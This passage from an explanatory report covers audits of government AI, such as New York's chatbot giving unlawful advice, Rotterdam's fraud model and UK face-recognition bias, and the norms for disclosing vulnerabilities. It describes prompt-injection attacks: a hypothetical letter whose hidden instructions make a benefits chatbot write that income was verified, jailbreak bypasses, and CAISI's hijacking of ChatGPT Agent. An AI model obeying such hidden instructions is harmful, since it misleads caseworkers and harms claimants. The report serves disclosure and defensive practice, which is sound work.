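The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch supreme audit institution, had done a similar but more technical review in 2022. Using its legal right to government information, it checked nine algorithms against requirements for governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. Six did not meet the basic requirements. One of these was a police model that predicted where and when crimes might happen, which the police were not checking for bias. Records of past policing can distort such predictions, just as old investigations can distort a fraud score.

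The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. In 2024, the Court of Audit surveyed AI in central government and counted 433 systems, only about 5% of which were in the register. Government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. The survey covered far more systems than the first audit, so it doesn't show whether the six that failed that audit had improved, but it suggests that many other agencies had learned little from those failures.

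### Tests of ordinary behaviour

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. Anyone could use it, so reporters needed no special access to test it. According to The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate by source of income. THE CITY (2024), a local news organisation, reported that the chatbot also wrongly said shops could refuse cash.

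The reporters tested the chatbot as a black box, without a jailbreak. They asked it the kind of question the city had built it to answer, then compared its replies with the law. Their examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, because reporters look for bad answers and don't draw a random sample. A business owner who relied on any one of those answers could have broken the law and harmed a worker or tenant. Publishing the questions carried little risk, because nobody could use them to break into anything.

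City officials had praised the chatbot as a safe and thoughtful source of information at a panel that same month, according to THE CITY's account of a recording. After the story appeared, the mayor's chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time. Software does improve with use, but the city could have improved the chatbot with volunteers before offering it to people who would act on its answers.

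The city left the chatbot online, according to the Associated Press report *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams said that staff were fixing the problems, and the site began telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The warning was a weak safeguard because the chatbot existed to answer legal questions, such as whether a shop owner may refuse cash.

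Twenty-one months after the reporters' test, the city's own auditor, the New York City Comptroller, reached a similar conclusion. In the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, the Comptroller's auditors said that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In a December 2025 summary, the Comptroller added that the chatbot could not answer basic questions about city services. The audit covered all of MyCity, the online platform that included the chatbot, and the city had spent more than $100 million on the platform.

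A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then decided to shut the chatbot down. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he called it "unusable" and presented the closure as one way to help reduce a budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to StateScoop. The chatbot has since gone offline, and Futurism's *Fight City Hall* reports that a notice in its place says the "beta test has ended". Reporters had proved in 2024 that the chatbot gave unlawful advice, and although the city got rid of it only after an election and a budget problem, their evidence probably made the decision easier to defend.

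Journalists had much deeper access in Rotterdam, where the city had used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year and choose whom to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, which covered 12,707 earlier investigations. In 2023 they published a reconstruction of how the model worked. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, and the journalists could change a detail and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, being a parent, being young or speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score.

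This white-box testing showed how the model treated people, which a claimant could not have learned from a letter announcing an investigation. The journalists were looking for unfairness, but the same access would have let someone work out how to lower a score dishonestly, much like the claimant who leaves the optional box empty. There was little left to exploit by the time of the reconstruction, because Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021 after the city's own audit office warned of biased results. Officials told the journalists that they had not been able to rule out bias.

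The British police were still using their system when the results of its tests came out. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the face recognition that police use to search for suspects among photographs in a national database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, published the results in December 2025. The scientists measured how often a search produced a false match when the person was not in the database at all. At one lower setting for how similar two faces had to be, they found these rates:

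| Person in the search image | Searches that produced a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At that setting, roughly one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database would have produced a match to someone else. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, though it doesn't lead straight to an arrest because officers are supposed to examine the results. The average for Black people understates the problem for Black women, whose false match rate was about 25 times that of Black men.

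A stricter setting reduces the bias, but it also produces fewer leads. *The Guardian* reported that police chiefs ordered a stricter setting after learning of the bias in 2024, then reversed the order when forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, so the forces had reason to complain. But they were asking to keep a tool that they knew made more mistakes about some groups than others, and the public learned of this only a year later.

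The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm, in which independent tests had found no statistically significant bias, and that it planned to trial it in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to review how forces used the technology. Of the three tests of ordinary behaviour, this one produced the clearest numbers, because scientists controlled the images and knew the right answers. They did not test what would happen if a suspect wore a disguise designed to defeat the software, or if an insider altered the database.

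### Tests missing from the public record

These seven studies can't support an estimate of how often government AI fails, because they count different things, from suspected faults to missing authorisations, and the systems weren't chosen at random. Reporters could test New York's chatbot because it was open to the public. Rotterdam's model became famous partly because outsiders obtained it. Models that other governments keep secret could be better or much worse.

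Many tests never become public, because governments classify them or leave publication to the agency that paid for them. Agencies have a motive to withhold bad results, but they may also see no reason to publish good results from routine tests, so the missing results could make the overall picture either worse or better. The GAO's covert test of commercial chatbots doesn't fill this gap, because those products belong to companies.

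The largest gap is in tests of agents and other AI that can open records or take actions. None of the seven studies reports testing whether a government system would follow instructions hidden in a document, although researchers have shown repeatedly that such attacks work on similar commercial products. An agency may have tested its own grant agent this way and fixed a serious vulnerability, but an applicant would have no way to tell that agency from one that never ran the test.

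## How does software security decide when to publish a vulnerability?

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to tell the public that a product has a vulnerability. Suppose a researcher discovers that the benefits chatbot's lookup tool opens any claim without checking who is asking. If the researcher tells nobody, the agency may never fix the tool. Posting the method online would warn claimants that strangers can read their records, but it would also show strangers how to do it.

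### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Under *secrecy*, only the finder and perhaps the product's owner ever know about the vulnerability. The argument for secrecy is that finding a vulnerability takes skill and time, and publishing it gives the result to people who have neither. Secrecy works if nobody else finds the vulnerability and the owner fixes it without outside pressure, but owners have little reason to hurry when their customers don't know about the problem.

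*Full disclosure* means publishing all the details of a vulnerability immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters argue that skilled attackers may already know about the vulnerability, that users can protect themselves once they know too, and that embarrassment makes owners act. In 2000, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that holding back details for 45 days helped attackers, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". But full disclosure gives the details to many attackers who could never have found the vulnerability themselves. And claimants can't protect themselves by avoiding the chatbot, because its lookup tool can open the records of people who have never used the chatbot.

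Most of the industry has adopted a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*, which gives the owner a private head start before publication that researchers call an *embargo*. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports between finders and owners. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that announcing vulnerabilities needlessly, with no evidence that anyone is exploiting them, may not serve public safety. But it also finds that when no responsible route to publication exists, people who discover vulnerabilities often feel they must publish to force the owner to act.

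### From report to publication

In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and counterparts in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published a guide to running a disclosure programme. For the lookup tool, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher *reports* the vulnerability, with the steps to reproduce it and the likely harm. The agency should have posted a contact address where researchers will look for it.
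2. The agency *acknowledges* the report, ideally within two or three business days.
3. The agency *validates* it. An engineer logs in as one invented claimant, tries to open another's record and decides how urgent the problem is.
4. The integrator writes a *fix*, checks whether other tools make the same mistake, and asks the researcher to test the repair. Until it is ready, the agency can switch the lookup tool off as a mitigation.
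5. The agency drafts an *advisory*, a notice that describes the vulnerability, its severity, the fix and any known exploitation. Advisories usually carry a number from the CVE list, an international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities.
6. The agency and the researcher agree on a date for *publication*.

Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) adds that the guide warns against blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", in which an owner repairs a product without telling anyone why. According to @IT's *脆弱性報告を受け付けない企業は危うい？* (2026), a Japanese account of the guide, the agencies make an exception for software that only governments use and recommend non-public procedures for it. This makes some sense, because an advisory is mainly meant to get customers to install a fix, and such software has no outside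 customers. But the claimants would have no way to find out that their records had been open.

If an owner never replies, the finder can warn the owner and publish alone, or ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the owner themselves. They plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact, so an owner can't extend the embargo by ignoring them. CERT/CC forwards reports about US government websites to CISA.

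### The current deadlines

CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule in October 2000 and has kept it since. Two other organisations that find many vulnerabilities changed their deadlines within days of each other in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced new rules for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software.

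| Organisation | Time from report to publication | If attackers are already exploiting it | Room for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Probably sooner | Negotiable, for example when a standard has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days, with or without a fix; 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 | 7 days, under Google's general policy | Rare exceptions |
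| Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity; 45 days for the rest | 7 days | 14 days if the owner is making progress; longer for critical infrastructure |

Google's Project Zero also stopped giving users a fixed period to install a fix. Under its 90+30 policy, which applied until November, an owner who released a fix on day 83 could expect the details to become public on day 113. Now they come out on day 90, which leaves users a week to install it. From 2028 they'll come out on day 30, more than seven weeks before the owner in this example releases the fix. Silvanovich argues that the waiting period had become pointless because attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out almost immediately what was fixed. Anthropic disagrees in part, and will still generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical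 details.

They also disagree about whether severity should change the deadline. Anthropic gives owners less time to fix more serious vulnerabilities. Project Zero gives the same time for all of them, because severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find the vulnerability. Project Zero is right about discovery, but an owner with ten vulnerabilities to fix and time for only three should start with the most damaging.

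In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of publishing an early notice within about a week of reporting a vulnerability. The notice names the owner, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It was meant for companies that build on other companies' products, so that a phone maker, for example, can start asking its chip supplier about a repair months before the details come out. The November 2026 announcement doesn't mention the trial, though Project Zero's website still links to a page about it. Even a notice this short shows attackers which product to search, and that probably helps them more now that they can search with AI.

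### Governments as operators

Besides the published policy and safe harbour described earlier, CISA's 2020 *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires civilian agencies to be able to receive unsolicited reports. It also gave them 30 days to register a security contact for each of their .gov domains. Agencies don't have to pay people who report vulnerabilities. Their policies could cover only some systems at first, but had to cover every system reachable from the internet by September 2, 2022, according to a Congressional Research Service timetable. A benefits chatbot on a public website would therefore fall within its agency's policy.

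CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) compared vulnerability disclosure to dialling 911 and offered the agency's help when reports to other agencies failed. In 2026, a researcher at GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked passwords, found keys to CISA's cloud accounts in a public repository but could not reach CISA. He sent nine emails and got no answer. CISA learned of the problem on May 15, when a journalist asked about it, and later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Its disclosure platform was for vulnerabilities in other organisations' products. CISA deserves credit for publishing an account of the failure, which also shows that a disclosure policy achieves little if nobody reads the reports.

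Once a fix exists, the agency has to install it. A second directive, issued in June 2026 with deadlines that take effect on December 7, gives civilian agencies as little as three days to deal with the most dangerous vulnerabilities. The three-day limit applies only if a vulnerability meets four conditions: the system faces the public, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them full control. At one large agency that CISA studied, about 1% of vulnerabilities would have qualified, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't address vulnerabilities that have no patch. If an integrator wrote the lookup tool for a single agency, there will be no patch until somebody pays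 the integrator to write one.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers that sell hardware or software in the EU to have a coordinated disclosure policy. Most of the act's requirements are due to apply from December 11, 2027, but a reporting requirement starts on September 11, 2026. From then on, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72. A separate directive, NIS2, tells each member state to appoint a security response team that can mediate between finders and owners.

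The reports on active exploitation go to officials, not the public, often before a fix exists. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts warned that governments might use these reports for spying or that someone might steal them.

### Governments as holders of other people's vulnerabilities

Governments have an unusual conflict of interest because their intelligence agencies look for vulnerabilities to use. If the NSA finds one in a popular operating system, it can tell the manufacturer and protect every user, or keep quiet and use it to spy on a foreign ministry.

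The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or withhold it. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers or acquires a vulnerability not yet publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation. Other agencies with a stake, including those responsible for defence, commerce and homeland security, then say whether they agree. A board of their representatives settles disagreements. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same vulnerability, whether users would install a fix, and how much intelligence the government could gather by exploiting it. If the board decides to withhold a vulnerability, it should review the decision within a year.

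The charter has a large gap, because agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can restrict disclosure. An agency might therefore be able to buy an exploit on condition that it never tells the manufacturer. Outsiders also cannot calculate how often the government chooses disclosure. An unclassified report on 2023 stated that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but did not give the number withheld.

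Withholding a vulnerability can cause serious harm if others learn how to exploit it. The NSA had used a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows for years before it lost control of its exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit the next month. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The hospitals had had two months to install Microsoft's fix, which shows that disclosure doesn't protect users who don't update their systems.

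In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. Its members include the director of the NSA, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). Anyone can report to it, anonymously if they wish. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. Its official purpose is repair, but a researcher might hesitate to send it an unfixed vulnerability because the NSA also exploits vulnerabilities.

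### Does publication make owners act faster?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare how long companies took to patch public and secret vulnerabilities. Publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, so a 2% chance on a particular day would rise to almost 5%. Companies also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities.

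This was an observational study, so vulnerabilities that become public early may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how fast companies fix them. The data are also over twenty years old. A faster patch isn't necessarily safer for users either. In an earlier study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a company patched a vulnerability that had been secret until then, presumably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw.

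### How often do others find the same vulnerability?

Keeping a vulnerability secret is much easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often someone else does.

Ablon and Bogart, working for the research organisation RAND, obtained data on more than 200 exploits from a private group that develops them. The underlying vulnerabilities had stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. After one year, someone else had found and published about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a typical stockpile. The share that others had found is at least this high, because a foreign spy agency that found the same vulnerability would not have published it.

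In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library. They counted how often separate people reported the same vulnerability and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

The studies can both be right because they covered different vulnerabilities. RAND's came from specialists who had probably looked for flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues' came from products whose makers pay for reports, so thousands of people were searching the same code, often with the same tools. A bug in a chatbot that anyone can use seems closer to the second group. Neither study could measure how often attackers find vulnerabilities that defenders are keeping secret, which is what matters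 most.

If rediscovery happens at a constant rate, RAND's figure implies a 1.4% chance that someone else finds and publishes a vulnerability during a 90-day embargo and a 0.5% chance during a 30-day one. The Android figure implies 20% and 7%. Shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 therefore reduces the risk by about one percentage point using RAND's figure and 13 using the Android figure.

### Swire's model

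In a 2004 paper, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire proposed comparing how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Publishing a flaw in open-source software may help defenders a lot, because thousands of programmers can work on the repair, while skilled attackers could have read the code anyway. Publishing the position of a hidden minefield, by contrast, mostly helps the enemy.

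According to Swire, hiding a defence works best against an enemy's first attempt. It works less well when defenders can't change the defence between attacks, or when attackers can try many times, learn from each failure and tell each other what they learned. Attackers of a public chatbot can do all three, so secrecy alone protects it poorly.

However, publishing the lookup tool's missing check today would add attackers but no defenders, because only the agency and its integrator can repair the tool. Publishing makes more sense after the repair, when the method no longer works on this chatbot and other agencies that hired the same integrator need to know about it. But the model includes no numbers, so a government that wants secrecy can use it to justify secrecy by assuming that attackers know very little.

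### Project Glasswing and the flood of findings

Because of AI, more vulnerabilities are being found and attackers can exploit them faster. Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 100,000 by November 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*.

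In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects, and found thousands of suspected, unpatched vulnerabilities in software that runs much of the internet. Anthropic had to support its claims about the model without revealing to attackers what the model had found.

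Anthropic uses *hash commitments* for vulnerabilities that are still secret. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash or write a different document that produces it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company writes up each finding in a fixed format, computes the document's hash and puts it in a public ledger. Until the embargo ends, readers see only the hash and some basic information, such as a date and, later, a severity rating. Anthropic then releases the document, and anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

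A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact text by the time it posted the hash, but not that the vulnerability was real or serious. It also doesn't fully prove the dates in the ledger, which come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hashes. The method also needs a detailed document. If an auditor published only the hash of "the chatbot failed" or "the chatbot passed", a reader could hash both phrases and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this.

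According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger held 7,349 commitments on November 2. Claude models had found 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, 3,225 of them without this outside review. The maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, estimated that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported, so the average probably reflects the easier ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

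Bruce Schneier, a security researcher who co-wrote the 2017 rediscovery study, objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that the company released too little detail and expected people to trust it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a post for VulnCheck, which sells competing information about vulnerabilities, checked the ledger about five months after the launch. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the vulnerabilities that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck could make these comparisons only because Anthropic had published the ledger, which counts in the ledger's favour.

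Anthropic has also missed its own 90-day deadline for publishing some serious vulnerabilities. It admitted this in November and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but owners who see deadlines missed will take the next one less seriously.

### Do faster attacks favour shorter embargoes?

People use "time to exploitation" for two periods, which have opposite implications for how long an embargo should last. One is the time before an attacker independently finds a secret vulnerability. As that time shrinks, each day of embargo protects users less, which favours a shorter embargo. Anthropic reports, without giving a rate, that rediscovery is becoming more common because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Garrity found 18 vulnerabilities in the ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic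 reported them, which fits the claim but is too few to measure a trend. An increase is still very plausible, since anyone can now use similar models to search the same code.

The other period runs from publication to the first attack. The security company Rapid7 reported that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says 28.3% of vulnerabilities are exploited within 24 hours. That is almost certainly a share of those that attackers ever exploit, since most vulnerabilities never see a known attack. Defenders are much slower, taking a median of 43 days to completely fix vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those under attack, according to a Verizon report that CISA officials cited. On its own, this gap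 favours keeping details secret until most users have installed the fix.

Project Zero argues that a fix reveals the details of the vulnerability, so keeping them secret afterwards mainly misleads users about their safety. If so, faster attacks are a reason for shorter embargoes wherever the owner can deliver a fix quickly. The benefits chatbot is a good candidate for a short embargo because it runs in one place, so a single repair protects every claimant. The agency can also switch off the lookup tool on the day the report arrives. Face recognition software installed at hundreds of border gates would need a longer embargo.

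When no fix or mitigation is ready, publishing earlier mostly helps attackers. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned after Project Zero's announcement that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Some companies had similarly told Project Zero that owners who can't meet a deadline may stop trying, so it is shortening its deadline in stages. Arora and colleagues' result suggests that most owners will speed up under pressure, but they studied companies that received far fewer reports. If an owner has hundreds of unfixed vulnerabilities and a 30-day limit, coordinated disclosure could result in vulnerabilities being published unfixed, as in full disclosure, only a month later.

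## Why do those rules fit AI vulnerabilities poorly?

Coordinated disclosure suits vulnerabilities like the lookup tool's missing check, because the integrator can repair the tool before anyone publishes the details. The same chatbot could have a second problem that is much harder to disclose. A claimant might upload a letter containing hidden instructions, which the chatbot sometimes obeys by writing in its summary that the agency has already verified the claimant's income. A busy caseworker might then approve the claim based on that summary.

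The usual rules assume that a patch exists, that the flaw is in an identifiable version, that it appears every time someone repeats the steps, that one owner can fix it, and that everyone agrees it is a defect. All five are true of the lookup tool, but each is at best partly true of the letter.

### Patches that only lower the odds

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives vendors a key role because they provide the fixes. A developer can train its model to ignore more hidden instructions, but this makes the attack rarer without ruling it out. Preamble, an AI security company, recounts in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that it reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 had no quick fix, and the vulnerability was still there months later. Preamble has a commercial interest in having been early, but later tests support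 its account of how hard the problem is to fix. AISI found that safeguards had improved but that people could still bypass them in some way on every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

This makes it unclear when an embargo should end. If new training cuts the letter's success rate from 30% to 3%, the developer can fairly claim a large improvement. But if each attempt is independent, someone who uploads 50 such letters still has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. The parties could agree on a target rate in advance, or end the embargo once the agency has a mitigation that doesn't depend on the model.

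Developers also disagree with researchers about how fixable these flaws are. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from just a few examples. Both sides could be right, since a developer might block one class within days and still take years to deal with the rest.

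### Unclear versions and unreliable results

An advisory for ordinary software lists the versions users should replace. An agency that rents a model over the internet may not know which version it is using, because the developer can update the model without the agency noticing. The chatbot's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, documents and tools, so two agencies with the same model can get different results from the same letter.

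Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Someone who reports the letter should include the date and time of each attempt, so that the agency and the developer can look up what was running. The developer may change the model before anyone investigates, and without those times nobody will be able to tell whether the flaw has gone or the test was different.

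Chance can also lead an engineer to dismiss a real vulnerability. If a letter works 30% of the time, there is a 34% chance that three attempts will all fail, and the engineer might then close the report as a mistake. With nine attempts, the chance that all of them fail falls to about 4%. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as successes.

Some attacks work in a laboratory but not in practice. CSET's *Securing AI* warns that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore obstacles such as getting access to the system or changes in lighting, and recommends that people who disclose vulnerabilities try harder to provide a working attack. For the border gate, a working attack would have to fool the actual camera rather than a copy of the software. Providing one makes a report more convincing, but the evidence an owner needs is often something an attacker could use.

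### Disputes over what counts as a defect

Few people would defend a lookup tool that shows strangers' records. AI companies are much less willing to accept reports about what their models say. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. These are the shares of policies that accepted each kind of report, among policies that addressed AI:

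| Problem | Accepted |
|---|---|
| A breach of an ordinary security goal, such as exposing private data | 91% |
| Model extraction, or copying a model by studying its answers | 90% |
| Adversarial examples, or inputs altered to make a model misjudge them | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination, or invented statements | 17% |

Most of these companies would accept a report about the letter, but not one about a chatbot that invents a savings limit. Their reluctance is understandable, because a developer can't promise that every answer will be right and doesn't know this year's limit. But a claimant who doesn't apply because of the invented limit still loses money. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 real incidents. They found that vendors and academic researchers tended to address technical vulnerabilities, while most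 of the public incidents concerned the AI's output.

Writing down what the system should do before anyone tests it can help settle such disputes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a reporting process that extends beyond security vulnerabilities in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, and organisers tried it at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received a description of the model's purpose and limits, had to support their reports with valid statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel. A benefits agency could similarly publish a rule that its chatbot must state the current savings limit. A wrong limit would then be a flaw in the agency's system, even if the developer's policy did not cover it.

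### Who needs to know about the letter?

The usual advice is to report a vulnerability to whoever owns the system. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre refers to people who want to report "directly to the organisation responsible". Responsibility for the letter, however, is divided.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Switch off uploads, have caseworkers read every letter, recheck past claims | Change the model |
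| The integrator | Make the summary take the income check from the agency's own records, and warn its other customers | Stop the model from obeying hidden text |
| The developer | Train the model to resist, and warn its customers | Change the agency's tools or procedures |
| Other agencies using the model | Test their own systems and apply similar mitigations | Act on a flaw they haven't heard of |
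| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Find and warn the organisations affected | Repair the chatbot |

The auditor should give the agency and the integrator the full details on the first day, because they can stop the harm soonest. The developer also needs the details, since it can't train the model against an attack it hasn't seen, but its fix will probably take the longest and help this agency the least.

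Other agencies are harder to warn. The integrator knows only its own customers, and the developer may have sold the model through a cloud company without learning which agencies use it. The risk also depends on how each agency uses the model. An agency that uses it to draft press releases faces little risk from the letter, while one that uses it to approve grants may face more risk than the benefits agency does.

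Sending the full letter to every agency would endanger the embargo. If 40 agencies received it and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. To protect themselves, most agencies need to know only that uploaded text can alter a summary, and that the summary shouldn't be the only evidence in an income check. Any agency that wants to test its own chatbot can ask the coordinator for more information.

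When hundreds of ordinary software products share a flaw because they contain the same encryption library, their makers can search their products for that library. An attack on one language model can also work on a competitor's model that shares none of its code, so nobody can list the affected products without testing them. Piao and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported such a flaw to several companies that sold language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

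Two organisations can also each decline responsibility for the same report. One NCSC disclosure policy excludes vulnerabilities in third-party systems. If the benefits agency had the same rule, it might send the researcher to the developer, which might reply that the fault lies in how the integrator used its model.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep findings from reaching other agencies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to keep findings secret, even after the flaw is repaired, unless the company consents. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. A government auditor who accepted similar terms might lose the right to warn other agencies, so auditors should read the terms before they submit anything.

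Sometimes information about a flaw is public but never reaches the people who need it. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), published by Carnegie Mellon University, is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. It points out that academic researchers knew the flaws in the algorithms well but had no clear line of communication to the people who ran systems built on them. A benefits agency could buy a chatbot with a weakness that researchers had described years earlier. An embargo would be pointless because the research is already public, and the agency mainly needs someone to tell it that the research applies to its chatbot.

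### AI flaws that behave like ordinary bugs

Many problems in AI products are ordinary software bugs. The missing check in the lookup tool and the failure to clear a conversation at logout are examples, and an exposed password for the agency's account with the model's developer would be another. In each case someone can find the faulty code or setting, fix it and confirm that the fix works, so the usual deadlines work.

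Piao and colleagues describe a broader view, in which the mechanism matters less than the result. Under this view, a command that exposes private data counts as a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This is a good way to judge whether a report is urgent, but it doesn't help the parties decide how to repair the flaw or when to publish.

The letter exploits an ordinary bug as well as a weakness in the model. The model's tendency to follow hidden instructions may last for years, but letting the model write "income verified" was a design mistake that the integrator can correct within a normal embargo. The auditor could therefore split the report in two. The agency would disclose the design mistake once the integrator had fixed it, and the developer would work on the model for as long as it takes. The first publication would reveal a little about the second problem,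 but attackers already know that language models can follow hidden instructions, so a general description that leaves out the letter would add little.

### OpenAI's work with the two institutes

OpenAI's 2025 work with the American and British institutes involved both kinds of repair. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which the company published on September 12, 2025, describes tests of its models and of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user.

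Early access to the agent helped CAISI's staff understand its design, and they attacked the product after OpenAI released it in July. They found two software vulnerabilities that at first looked impossible to exploit because of the product's other defences. They then combined the two with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

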